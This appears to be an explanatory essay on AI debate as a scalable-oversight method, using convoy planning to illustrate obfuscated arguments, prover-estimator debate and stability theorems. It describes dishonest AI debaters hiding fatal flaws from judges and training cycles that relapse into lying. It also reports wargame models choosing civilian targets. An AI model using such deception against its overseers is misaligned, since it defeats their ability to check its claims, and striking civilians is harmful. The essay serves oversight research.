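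In practice, two routes are rarely equally safe. If coastal missiles reduce the convoy's chance of getting through on an unguarded northern route to 0.7, and the other figures stay the same, the best mixed strategy is to sail north 60% of the time. This guarantees a 0.54 chance of getting through. The convoy should take the worse route more often because the enemy has more reason to guard the better one. Many judges would find this absurd, and a dishonest B could win by asking why the ships should usually go where fewer get through. Irving and colleagues worry about arguments that depend on reasoning unfamiliar to the judge, since the honest debater must first convince the judge that the reasoning is sound. The judge would probably need only a short lesson in game theory, but would need it before the debate.

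The US Navy had such an analysis by 1953. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, condensed from a paper written for the Navy Department that year, has one player allocate ships and escorts among several routes while the other allocates submarines. A staff could use a similar model to check the percentages A proposes, but the result would depend on the staff's estimates of the losses on each route.

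### Haywood and the Bismarck Sea

US doctrine in the 1950s dealt with an unpredictable enemy by planning for what the enemy could do. It told commanders to select the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities, according to *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954). Haywood compared this with John von Neumann's theory of games, in which a cautious player picks the option whose worst result is least bad. He considered the doctrine conservative, and used game theory to analyse the risk a commander takes by departing from it.

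One of his cases, the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943, also involved a convoy with two possible routes. Japan was sending about 6,900 troops from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea, and the ships could pass north or south of New Britain. Bainbridge (2016) explains in a school exercise, *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, that radio intercepts had given the Americans the convoy's starting point, destination and date. In the textbook version of the game, the Americans decide where to concentrate their search aircraft, and each result is measured by the number of days they can bomb the convoy.

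| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Americans search north | 2 days | 2 days |
| Americans search south | 1 day | 3 days |

The Americans get at least two days of bombing if they search north, and the Japanese can limit them to two by sailing north. Neither side could do better by learning the other's choice, so neither needs to keep its choice secret. In the actual battle, both sides chose north, and the Allies sank all eight transports and four destroyers.

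A debate about a named plan would give the right answer in the Bismarck Sea game, where the result is two days whichever side names a route first. A judge can check whether the order matters by running the debate both ways. In the island convoy's game, the two orders give 0.3 and 0.9, and the judge can tell from the gap that secrecy matters.

*Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, published more than three decades after Haywood's article, reports that facts revealed long afterwards complicate the history and bear on the article's central argument. A wartime staff is worse placed than a historian because it may not know what the enemy has intercepted, and so may analyse the wrong game.

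Haywood's question about risk also applies to the island convoy. Suppose intelligence officers think there is an 80% chance that the enemy will guard the south. Sailing north then succeeds with probability 0.78, compared with 0.6 from a coin toss. But if the enemy has anticipated this reasoning, it will guard the north, and the probability falls to 0.3. The commander should follow the forecast only if the chance that the enemy has anticipated this reasoning is below about 38%. B can raise that possibility in a debate, but the judge has no obvious way to estimate how likely it is.

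### Chance and hidden moves in complexity theory

The two-route game can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic, but a campaign may involve hundreds of moves. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys the main results from complexity theory on how much harder such games become when some moves are random or hidden.

Random moves make little difference to which problems debate can decide. In "Games Against Nature" (1985), Christos Papadimitriou replaced one of the two players with coin tosses and asked whether the other player could win at least half the time. He proved that these games cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as games against an opponent who plays to win. In "Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions", Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues strengthened this result by proving that debates in which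 one side speaks at random still cover PSPACE when the judge tosses a few coins and reads only a fixed number of bits.

In the lucky voyage, A won by choosing the weather. A can't do this if it has to state probabilities instead of describing one voyage. Suppose A claims a 60% chance of success, and everyone agrees that the first day has a one-in-three chance of calm seas. A must then give the chance of success after each kind of day, say 80% after a calm one and 50% after a rough one. The judge checks that these average to 60%, weighted by the chance of each kind of day. B disputes one of the two figures, and A breaks that figure down by the next day's weather. A's figures therefore have to account for bad days as well as good ones.

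This method requires the debaters to know the exact chance of success from every position they reach. Condon and colleagues studied a similar problem to a convoy's journey. A traveller crosses a network in which any link may fail before the next step, with a probability that depends on where the traveller is. They proved that estimating the traveller's best chance of arriving, even very roughly, is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In the worst cases, an honest planner would have no practical way to find the chance of success it was supposed to defend.

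Hidden moves make a larger difference. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) analyses games in which a referee passes messages between two players and may hide some of each player's moves from the other. The players must be allowed to use mixed strategies, as the convoy's commander was. The table gives the results for games with many rounds and one result for teams.

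| Type of game | Problems it covers |
|---|---|
| Both players see every move | PSPACE |
| Both players see every move, and one plays at random | PSPACE |
| Some moves are hidden, but both players remember everything they have seen | EXP |
| Some moves are hidden, and the player defending the claim forgets some of what it has seen | NEXP |
| Two teams compete, and each member sees different things | NEXP with an NP oracle |

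EXP is the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. If they are right, an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge can't decide every game with hidden moves. When everything is visible, a player can choose the next move by looking at the current position. With hidden moves, the right choice also depends on what the enemy believes, which depends on what the player would have done in situations that never arose.

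The last row comes from Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity*. It fits war well because the captains of the convoy, the escorts and the tanker see different things and can't always talk to one another. The same is true of the submarine captains. For a team with no enemy, finding out whether it has a good joint strategy is as hard as any problem in NEXP. Adding a competing team makes the problem harder still, putting it in the class of problems that a NEXP computation could solve if it also got instant answers to NP questions. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved this for teams of two or more. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* extended the classification to competing teams more generally, under one definition of rational competition.

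Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask only whether the first team has fixed instructions that work whatever the second team does, so their result doesn't cover plans that depend on a secret coin toss. Their question has the same form as a debate about a named route, and for the island convoy it would give 0.3.

Cross-examination of independent copies can in theory decide any problem in NEXP, so it could handle every row of the table except the last. The fourth row also helps explain why cross-examination works, because a fresh copy of A is in effect a player that has forgotten A's earlier answers. Hiding those answers from the copy makes it harder for A to lie, although hidden information also makes the enemy harder to analyse.

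Games in which each side makes a single secret choice are much easier, even if the list of choices is enormous. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* shows that finding the value of such a game to within a fixed margin is in a complexity class well inside what debate can decide, although finding the exact value is EXP-hard. A can write a short list of plans, and the commander will pick one at random. B names the enemy's best response to the list, and the judge averages the results of that response against each plan. For the convoy, the list is just "north, south". If the enemy had 1,000 possible responses, a standard sampling argument shows that a list of about 350 entries would always be enough to come within ten percentage points of the best guarantee.

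These are worst-case results, and a particular campaign may be far easier than the hardest game of its type. Computers beat professionals at poker, where the cards are hidden, but poker, unlike a military campaign, has fixed rules and an agreed score.

### The debater is not the enemy

In all these theorems the opponent is a player in the game, but the enemy takes no part in the debate about the convoy. B only proposes what the enemy might do, and B's incentives differ from the enemy's.

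B is rewarded for convincing the commander, while the enemy benefits from stopping the ships. A submarine ambush is familiar and easy to explain, so B may propose one even if the enemy would choose a more unusual attack. The enemy may also have aims that don't directly oppose the convoy's. For example, it might let the ships through to avoid angering a neutral state whose sailors are aboard. A plan that survives the most damaging attack B can propose is still safe in that case, but the commander may have rejected a cheaper plan unnecessarily.

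Debates are usually between two copies of the same network, which adds another difficulty. Irving and colleagues recommend this because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. But the two copies have learned from the same data, so if A doesn't know that the enemy has converted a merchant ship to refuel its submarines, B probably doesn't know either. The real enemy has different training, different information and a strong reason to look for moves the planners overlooked.

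In practice, B cannot search every move open to the enemy, so its value depends on whether it finds the moves that a real enemy would find. If it could search them all, the plan would be safe against any opponent, however that opponent thought.

### Red teams and simulated enemies

People have long done this job, but there is little measured evidence of how well they do it. Oren (2026) argues in *Maximize Your Returns* that the US Army should put trained red-team members in its divisions, brigades and battalions. He found only 235 red-team positions across the active Army, National Guard and Army Reserve in September 2024. The Army's red-teaming school at Fort Leavenworth, which began teaching the subject in 2004, lost its $2.5 million in funding in October 2021.

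Oren's best example of modelling an enemy is the Allied deception before the Normandy landings in 1944. American planners considered how the Germans saw themselves and the Allies, and how the Allies saw both sides. They invented an army group near the Pas-de-Calais, used false radio traffic and visual displays to make it seem real, and kept German defenders in place after the landings began elsewhere. Oren also cites a retired general who credits expert red-team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division in Panama.

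These cases show that planners can sometimes predict an enemy's reasoning very well. They don't show how often, because Oren draws on doctrine, selected history and interviews, and makes no comparison with similar plans that had no red team. The Normandy planners also had an advantage that B would lack, because they were trying to shape the enemy's beliefs and didn't have to guess them unaided.

Language models can play the enemy more cheaply and as often as a staff likes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acting for the states involved. All three models chose civilian targets in some of the simulations. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. Drinkall's measure of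 that harm rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The choice of model could therefore decide whether the convoy plan passes. An enemy played by LLaMA-3.1 might bomb the neutral port where the tanker is loading, while one played by Gemini-2.5 might not. The study doesn't show which is more realistic, because Drinkall set out to measure legal and moral risk and did not compare the models with the behaviour of any real state. All three models are also well behind current ones.

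*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports a failure that matters more for B. In an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025, Army strategists used Donovan, Scale AI's planning system, to help draft a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output, and the human facilitator noticed the omission. If B had been built on the same system, it might have argued skilfully about the cyber-attack without addressing what else China wanted.

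In a wargame on 18 July, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players didn't realise this until 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." A debating opponent might have caught this flaw, because a judge can check facts like resource limits. It would have been less likely to catch the missing Taiwan question if it had learned from the same data as Donovan.

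Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is unable, by design, to reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, is too weak to support this conclusion. In the July 18 game, Donovan was running GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. The one missed topic could also be due to either a limit of the technology or a poor prompt, and the students had missed it too.

A staff could reduce the danger of shared blind spots by collecting enemy moves from several differently trained models and a human red cell before the debate starts, then requiring A to answer all of them. Adding a move can only lower A's guarantee or leave it unchanged, so it can't make a bad plan look good. However, a move the enemy couldn't carry out might make a good plan look bad, so A must be free to challenge each move, and the staff must be able to check whether the enemy has the ships, fuel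 and time to make it.

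## Can a short debate find the flaw in a long plan?

Military plans can run to hundreds of pages, while a debate may last only a few exchanges. Irving and colleagues point out that most long arguments are long because they cover many sub-arguments, and a debate follows only one of them. Suppose planner A supports the convoy plan with 12 claims, each of those with 12 more, and each of those with another 12. The full argument ends in 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 small claims, but a debate goes down three levels and ends at one of them.

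To expose a flaw in the plan, B has to pick a branch that contains one at every level. If B picks a branch without a flaw, the debate ends on a true claim and A wins with a bad plan. In the 2018 theorem, B never makes this mistake because it has unlimited computing power. A real debater in B's role may conclude with confidence that the plan contains a flaw but be unable to locate it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

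In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number. A fast test shows that this number is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

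A nevertheless claims that the number has no prime factors. It picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. B knows from the test that at least one of these two claims is false. But if B could reliably tell which, it could repeat the question on smaller and smaller ranges until it found a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time.

B can also present its own argument, a proof that the test works. A then copies B's complaint and claims that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it can't identify which. The judge now has two long arguments, each attacked by an opponent who can't point to a mistake. Every step the judge checks in B's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in A's.

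Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate. B could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof, so failing to find a mistake in A's argument is weaker evidence that the argument is sound than failing to find one in B's. They worry more about arguments without such a visible difference. In their debates between people, they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long and dependent on nearly every step, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Other experts might have been better at finding the flaws, but Barnes and Christiano had not tested this systematically.

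To build such an argument, A picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. A supports the answer by assuming the sub-claim, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's formal logic version, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there is one false claim among 1,024.

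The same thing can happen to the convoy. Suppose B has read a reliable intelligence report that one enemy submarine is waiting somewhere along the southern route, but the report doesn't give its location. A claims that the route is clear. It divides the route into 12 sea areas, each area into 12 squares and each square into 12 patches, and claims that each of the 1,728 patches is free of submarines. B knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which one, and its guess will be wrong 1,727 times out of 1,728. A patrol aircraft searches the patch that B names and finds nothing, so A wins.

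Searching more patches doesn't help much. If the aircraft search 100 patches at random, they find the submarine about 6% of the time. They would have to search 95% of the route to have a 95% chance of finding it. B could argue from the report instead, but A could reply that the source, the translation or the date must be wrong, without saying which.

Suppose instead that the report is wrong and the route is clear. An honest A would present the same list of 1,728 patches, and a dishonest B would insist that one of them hides a submarine. The commander would see the same debate as before, so a rule that lets B win the first debate on a general suspicion would also let B win this one.

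Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, which means the argument must be either small or robust enough to be correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument behind them, because experts are often right to be confident even when they can't write out their reasons in steps a layperson could check. An intelligence officer who has followed a submarine fleet for twenty years may well be in this position. In complexity theory terms, debaters with realistic computing power can no longer cover PSPACE, only a class called MA, which is roughly the set of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check with a fast program.

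### Questions with a planted answer

One attempted repair requires A to show that it can answer questions of this kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which B makes up a similar question whose answer it secretly knows. For factoring, B multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of A whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, B produces the factor and wins. For the convoy, B could write sonar records for an imaginary stretch of sea, hide a submarine in them, and ask a fresh copy of A whether that sea is clear.

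The repair works only if B can plant questions that A can't tell from real ones, and B can't always do this. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a program whose output is easy to compute but practically impossible to work backwards from. For some puzzles built on such functions, making up a question with a known answer is too hard. The post leaves open which problems the method can handle.

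### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give B an easier job. B no longer has to find the false claim, and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A must then show where B's probabilities are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. In this protocol A is the prover and B the estimator, and they proceed as follows:

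1. A says whether the main claim is true. B gives a probability that it is.
2. A says whether B's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. B gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination, using B's probabilities, and a simple program works out whether the claim would then be true. On average, A gains if B's new probabilities disagree with its earlier one in the direction that A predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
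5. A chooses the sub-claim on which it thinks B is most wrong, and the two repeat the process from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a person answers the remaining question, and A gains or loses according to how far B's probability was from that answer.

For the submarine, B can say that exactly one of the 12 areas is not clear and that each is equally likely to be that one. Each area then has an 11/12 chance of being clear. B also has to give probabilities for combinations of areas, because if the areas were independent, the separate figures would imply a 35% chance that the whole route is clear, and B knows that it isn't.

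A now has to pick an area where B is wrong. Most areas are clear, so B's figure is usually off by only 1/12, and by only 1/1,728 after three levels. If A always bets that B's figure is too low, it wins a tiny amount nearly every time and loses a large amount once in 1,728 times. On average, A gains nothing from the false claim, even though nobody has found the submarine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing software, where a reviewer who can't find a bug may still see where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

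### Stability

B could abuse this freedom by doubting a true claim. The protocol prevents this only if small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. Suppose B's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way the errors might be combined,

chance of a wrong verdict on the claim ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a low ρ is robust. ρ plays much the same role as the Lipschitz constant, but applies to one split at a time.

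The claim that all 12 areas are clear has a ρ of 12, because an error of 1/12 on each area is enough to make the verdict certainly wrong. The claim that the ships can unload in time has a ρ of 4. They can do so if a majority of the island's 12 landing craft (at least seven) work, and A says that eight do. The claim is false only if at least two of those eight are broken, so B would have to be wrong about each of the eight a quarter of the time for the verdict to be certainly wrong.

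Stability is also the reason the stakes rise. Suppose there are three levels of splitting, each with a ρ of 4, and B gives a true claim a probability of only 20%, an error of 80 percentage points. To stay consistent, B must be wrong by at least 20 points on some sub-claim, at least 5 points on some part of that sub-claim, and at least 1.25 points on the final question. The stakes grow by a factor of four at each level, so B loses the same amount wherever it gives up the lie, even though the error shrinks. An honest A pursues the largest error at each level, and B loses four times what it gained by lying at the start.

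### What the prover-estimator theorem guarantees

The first half of the main result, Theorem 6.1, concerns an honest A that can answer every sub-claim correctly and splits its claims in a ρ-stable way. In a debate with d levels, this A earns an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power B has. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, the minimum is 1/256.

The second half limits a dishonest A's payoff. Whatever strategy A uses, some B can hold A's average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that A answers correctly, plus a small error η. An A that lies on a quarter of the questions therefore gets at most about three-quarters of 1/256. This half doesn't require stability, so a dishonest A gains nothing by making its arguments fragile. But both figures are averages, the second over many questions. They give A a reason to be honest in training, but a commander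 can't use them to be sure that the verdict on one particular plan is right.

The July 2026 version of the work corrects an error in this theorem. According to a footnote, an earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities where it needed marginal ones. A marginal probability is the chance that a sub-claim is true on its own, and a conditional probability is the chance that it is true given the answers to other sub-claims. In the submarine example, B's marginal probability that any one area is clear is 11/12. But if aircraft have already cleared the other 11 areas, B's conditional probability that the last one is clear is zero. If the route is really clear, B's error is very large in that last conditional probability but small in every marginal one, and A can attack only the marginal ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the corrected version's last three authors,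 found and fixed the mistake.

The theorem also allows B to be very large. Its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 69 billion for 12. The factor grows this quickly because B needs a separate probability for each combination of answers, and 12 sub-claims have 4,096 combinations. The error η must also be well below 1/256 in this example, or it would cancel out the advantage of honesty, and halving η makes B four times as large.

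Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q stays small. The factor is an upper limit from their proof, and a trained network might need far less. But the proof doesn't show how to train one. It constructs B with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the correct answers.

### Objecting to a fragile argument, or sampling it

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. A splits its claim into sub-claims and answers each one, and the answers must support the claim. B calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, A loses at once. Otherwise B picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on it. At the last level, a person checks A's answer.

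The measure of sensitivity comes from complexity theory and is called fractional block sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it equals the stability number ρ. To calculate it, B gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. If changing the answers to a group of sub-claims would overturn the verdict, the weights in that group must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that satisfies this rule is ρ, and B then picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights.

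Suppose the convoy can sail if the tanker and at least two of four escorts are ready, and A says that all five ships are. One wrong answer about the tanker would overturn the verdict, so the tanker gets a weight of 1. Three wrong answers about the escorts would also overturn it, so each escort gets a weight of 1/3. The weights total 2⅓, and B picks ships in proportion to these weights, choosing the tanker 43% of the time and each escort 14% of the time. If A is lying about whether the convoy can sail, either the tanker isn't ready or at least three escorts aren't, and in both cases B has at least a 43% chance of picking a false answer.

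B can do all this without knowing which answer is false, as long as it understands how the argument fits together. Each time B picks, it has at least a 1-in-ρ chance of continuing to follow a lie, so over d levels it catches a lying A with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Repeating the debate about ρ^d times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, makes an undetected lie unlikely. Unlike the prover-estimator theorem, this guarantee holds for each individual question, but it relies on a stronger kind of equilibrium.

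### Twelve sub-claims, three levels

When each split has 12 sub-claims and the argument is split three levels deep, the number of runs depends mainly on how much slack each split has. The table assumes the same kind of split at every level and leaves out the logarithmic factor.

| What the claim needs | What A says | Wrong answers that would overturn it | ρ | Runs (ρ³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 sub-claims | All 12 hold | 1 | 12 | 1,728 |
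| A majority (at least 7) | 7 hold | 1 | 7 | 343 |
| A majority (at least 7) | 8 hold | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| A majority (at least 7) | 9 hold | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| A majority (at least 7) | All 12 hold | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If all 12 sub-claims must hold, the protocol needs 1,728 runs. The full argument has only 1,728 small claims, so debate saves nothing over checking them all. If a majority is enough and eight hold, the protocol needs only 64 runs. Having nine working landing craft at each level instead of eight would cut the number of runs by more than half.

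The logarithmic factor matters in practice. When ρ is 4, 64 runs catch a lying A only about 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 191 runs. When all 12 sub-claims must hold, reaching 95% takes almost 5,200 runs, three times as many as it would take to check each small claim once. The extra runs are needed because random picks often repeat claims that the judge has already checked.

If one officer settles each final question with a ten-minute telephone call, 191 calls take about 32 hours. Checking all 1,728 claims would take 12 days of round-the-clock calls and would not finish before the convoy sails on day 8.

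### Why a cleverer protocol wouldn't help much

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions a checker needs. It applies even if the checker sees the entire argument, has an honest B to help, and may ask questions in any order. The only restriction is that the checker must treat human judgement as a black box, which answers questions but cannot be inspected. To be right at least 95% of the time, the checker must ask at least 0.9ρ^d questions. With three levels, that is 58 questions when ρ is 4 and 1,556 when all 12 sub-claims must hold.

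The submarine example shows why, since the submarine could be in whichever patch the staff's search plan is least likely to cover. No debate format changes that as long as the only way to learn about a patch is to look at it.

The lower bound counts both the judge's questions and B's, including those B answers itself by predicting what a person would say. If B can predict every answer, it can go through all 1,728 questions in moments and show the judge the single false claim, as in doubly-efficient debate. The limit then matters only for much larger arguments. For example, an argument with ten levels and 12 sub-claims per split has about 62 billion small claims, and a ρ of 4 reduces the number of runs to about a million. But B can't predict what an aircraft will find in a patch of sea. Every question of that kind takes a real flight, so even 1,728 questions are too many.

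A may get around the bound by finding another way to split the same claim, one with more slack. Another option is to open the black box. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, but they leave open whether some milder relaxation could help.

### Synchronised plans and plans with slack

Many military plans are closer to the first row of the table than to the last. In a tightly synchronised operation, the tanker must reach the meeting point on day 16, the escorts must arrive with it, aircraft must cover the refuelling, and a diversion must draw away the enemy's patrols during the same few hours. If any of these fails, the plan fails. With 12 such elements, ρ is 12 at the top level, no matter how carefully the staff has prepared each one.

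Plans with redundancy, such as a second tanker, a spare day in the timetable or more landing craft than the unloading needs, belong lower in the table because one wrong claim no longer decides the outcome. Most plans have redundancy in some parts and not in others. If the 12 top-level elements are all essential but the claims below them have slack, with a ρ of 4 at each of the two lower levels, the number of runs is about 12 × 4 × 4 = 192, which is more than 64 but far fewer than 1,728.

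Computers can check some of the fragile parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for precise claims, such as those in mathematics, and debate only the fuzzier ones. A program can check every entry in the convoy's timetable for conflicts, so even in a fragile timetable it would not miss one, but it can't check whether the tanker's crew will keep to the timetable.

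A plan can appear to have more slack than it does. Both protocols start from a rule that everyone accepts for combining the sub-claims. A rule such as "the ships can unload if at least seven craft work" is easy to defend. A rule such as "the submarines will stay north if at least seven of 12 intelligence reports say so" would also give a low ρ, but it would be a bad rule if several of the reports came from the same source. The debate could then confirm every report and still reach a false conclusion. The guarantees require that the rule give the right answer whenever the sub-claims are answered correctly. Li and colleagues also require that people be able to verify this easily, but a staff eager to make its plan look robust might not check carefully.

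### When a sound plan loses

Both protocols can reject a plan that would have worked. If the southern route is clear, an honest A says so and lists the 12 areas. In the sensitivity protocol with a limit of 4, A loses immediately because its argument has a ρ of 12. In prover-estimator debate with stakes that grow by a factor of four, B can deny that the route is clear and spread its error over the areas. After three levels, an error of 80 points has shrunk to about 0.05 points, and B gains almost seven times as much from the lie as it loses when a person answers the last question.

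Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it necessary that A lose with a fragile argument even when the argument is true, because their protocol can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones. They describe this as erring on the side of safety. The rule also suits their purpose, which is training, because an honest A that loses with a fragile argument has a reason to look for a stable one, and it needs only one. The drawbacks are a lost reward and perhaps some questions that the system never learns to answer in a way people can check.

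Strictness also has a military justification. In the 20-step convoy plan, a 3% chance of failure at each step left only a 54% chance of success. Commanders have good reason to distrust such plans even when every step looks sound, so a debate that exposes this fragility is useful to them.

But fragility affects the two sides unequally, so the protocols make it much easier to show that a synchronised plan will fail than to show that it will work. A must defend 12 claims to show that the plan will work, which gives a ρ of 12. A debater who knows the flaw can show that it will fail by naming one false claim, and ρ is then 1 because only an error about that claim could overturn the verdict.

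This is a serious problem when people will also die if a plan is rejected. Suppose the northern route is closed, and 200 people in the garrison will die if no supplies arrive. If the southern plan has a hidden flaw, the convoy and its 300 sailors will be lost, and the garrison will get nothing. If there is no flaw, nobody dies. Rejecting the plan leads to 200 deaths, while approving it leads, on average, to 500 deaths multiplied by the chance of a flaw. Approving the plan therefore saves lives on average whenever that chance is below 40%. A rule that rejects every fragile argument would reject the plan even if the chance were 5%.

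A headquarters that used these protocols would therefore need to know why a plan lost. If B led the debate to a false claim about the tanker, the plan has a known defect. If B only showed that the argument was too sensitive, this debate can't settle whether the plan is flawed, and the commander still has to estimate the chance that it is. B's opening probability in prover-estimator debate is one possible estimate, but the theorem guarantees only that some B exists whose errors A can't exploit on average. If both planners have overlooked the same thing, A won't notice that B's figure is wrong.

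### Proving that a question is too deep

A debate can also fail because the argument is too long for the time available. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to claim that an argument was too long, but only if they could prove it.

They explain the proof with a game. Suppose the debaters are arguing about who wins a long board game, and the debate may last only 100 moves. Alice says the game can't be resolved in that many moves. She and Bob then play it, with Alice trying to delay the end and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question had a short answer, so Alice's claim fails. If he can't, Alice has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate to cover.

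Alice has to force Bob into a long line of play when he has every reason to choose a short one, so the existence of long lines is not enough. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but researchers have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. These don't make the result of an ordinary game unknowable, because a player who wants a decision can avoid them.

In the convoy debate, B might claim that ten exchanges can't settle whether the enemy's submarines will move south. To rebut this, A has to settle the question within those ten exchanges. If A can produce recent photographs of every enemy submarine in dry dock, with repairs that will last beyond day 30, the staff can check the photographs and B's claim fails. If A has no such evidence, B can respond to a claim about past patrols by asking about new orders, and to a claim about orders by asking who gave them.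 If the tenth exchange still ends on something the staff can't check, B has shown that ten exchanges weren't enough.

B needs a different plea for the single waiting submarine. That argument is only three levels deep, so B can't say that the debate is too short to reach the bottom. The difficulty is that the bottom level has 1,728 patches, and a mistake about any one of them would overturn the verdict. B can prove this by calculating ρ, and the staff can check the calculation without sending out any aircraft.

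## Will the rival planners play honestly?

B could have bluffed by naming a patch of sea and insisting that the submarine was there, instead of admitting that the argument about the submarine was too fragile to settle. B has a reason not to bluff only if the rules reward honesty more than bluffing. The theorems about debate all conclude, in some form, that the rules do this, but they rely on different kinds of equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

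### What each theorem proves about honesty

| Theorem | What it proves | What the honest side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | The side with the true answer wins if both sides play optimally. | Unlimited computing power to find the winning moves |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | One honest strategy wins against every opponent. | An argument that it can write out in full |
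| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | For every fixed A, there is a B that stops A from profiting by lying, on average. | A version of B suited to the A it faces |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Honesty is each player's best strategy, whatever the other does. | An argument with enough slack, in which A can answer every sub-claim |

Game theorists call the 2025 arrangement a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best reply. Here A leads and B follows. The 2026 theorem guarantees one B that works against every lying A (∃B ∀A), while the 2025 theorem guarantees a suitable B for each A (∀A ∃B). The 2025 guarantee is weaker for the same reason that every throw in rock-paper-scissors loses to some other throw, but no single throw beats all the others.

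The 2025 proof builds B by playing A against itself many times, so A must stay fixed. During training, however, both planners keep changing. B may learn where A tends to overstate its case, and the next version of A may then overstate it somewhere else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating B several times for each update to A, so that A learns only from debates against a B that has adapted to A's current version.

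A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the opponent does, so it gives training a fixed target. In the 2026 protocol, B's dominant strategy is to pick sub-claims at random in proportion to their weights. Once B has learned to do that, it remains B's best strategy however A changes. Li and colleagues say that training for an equilibrium based on such a strategy is much more stable and tractable in practice. The reasoning is plausible, but they report no training runs that test it.

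Even a dominant strategy can be hard to learn if the alternatives do almost as well. Suppose a debate has three levels and a ρ of 4 at each. An honest A wins every time, but the theorem guarantees only that a lying A loses at least one run in 64. A could therefore lie about the main claim in every debate and still win up to 98% of runs. Repeating each debate before awarding the points would widen the gap between honesty and lying, but would also require more computation for training. And if B hasn't yet learned to pick sub-claims properly, A may be able to lie without ever losing. For example, if B always asks about the escorts, A can safely lie about the tanker.

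### Why training may not find honesty

All four theorems describe what good strategies can achieve, but none describes a training run. Real networks also never play perfectly, so it matters how planners behave when they are close to the optimum. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal planners would still try to be honest and only miss some arguments, but they call this "far from a solid argument". They expect the behaviour to depend heavily on the judge, especially on how the judge weighs a better argument against the exposure of a flaw. For example, if the commander judging the debate always preferred the more impressive briefing, the planners would learn to give impressive briefings.

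Training could also alternate between honesty and lying. In the cycle that Irving and colleagues describe, both planners first learn to be honest and to spot flaws. Once neither of them lies, they get no practice at catching lies and forget how. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Trainers can sometimes prevent this by making each planner also debate older versions of its opponent. The first AlphaGo system used a pool of past opponents, while later versions did without one. A headquarters would receive a planner frozen at one point in its training, and that point could fall in the dishonest part of a cycle.

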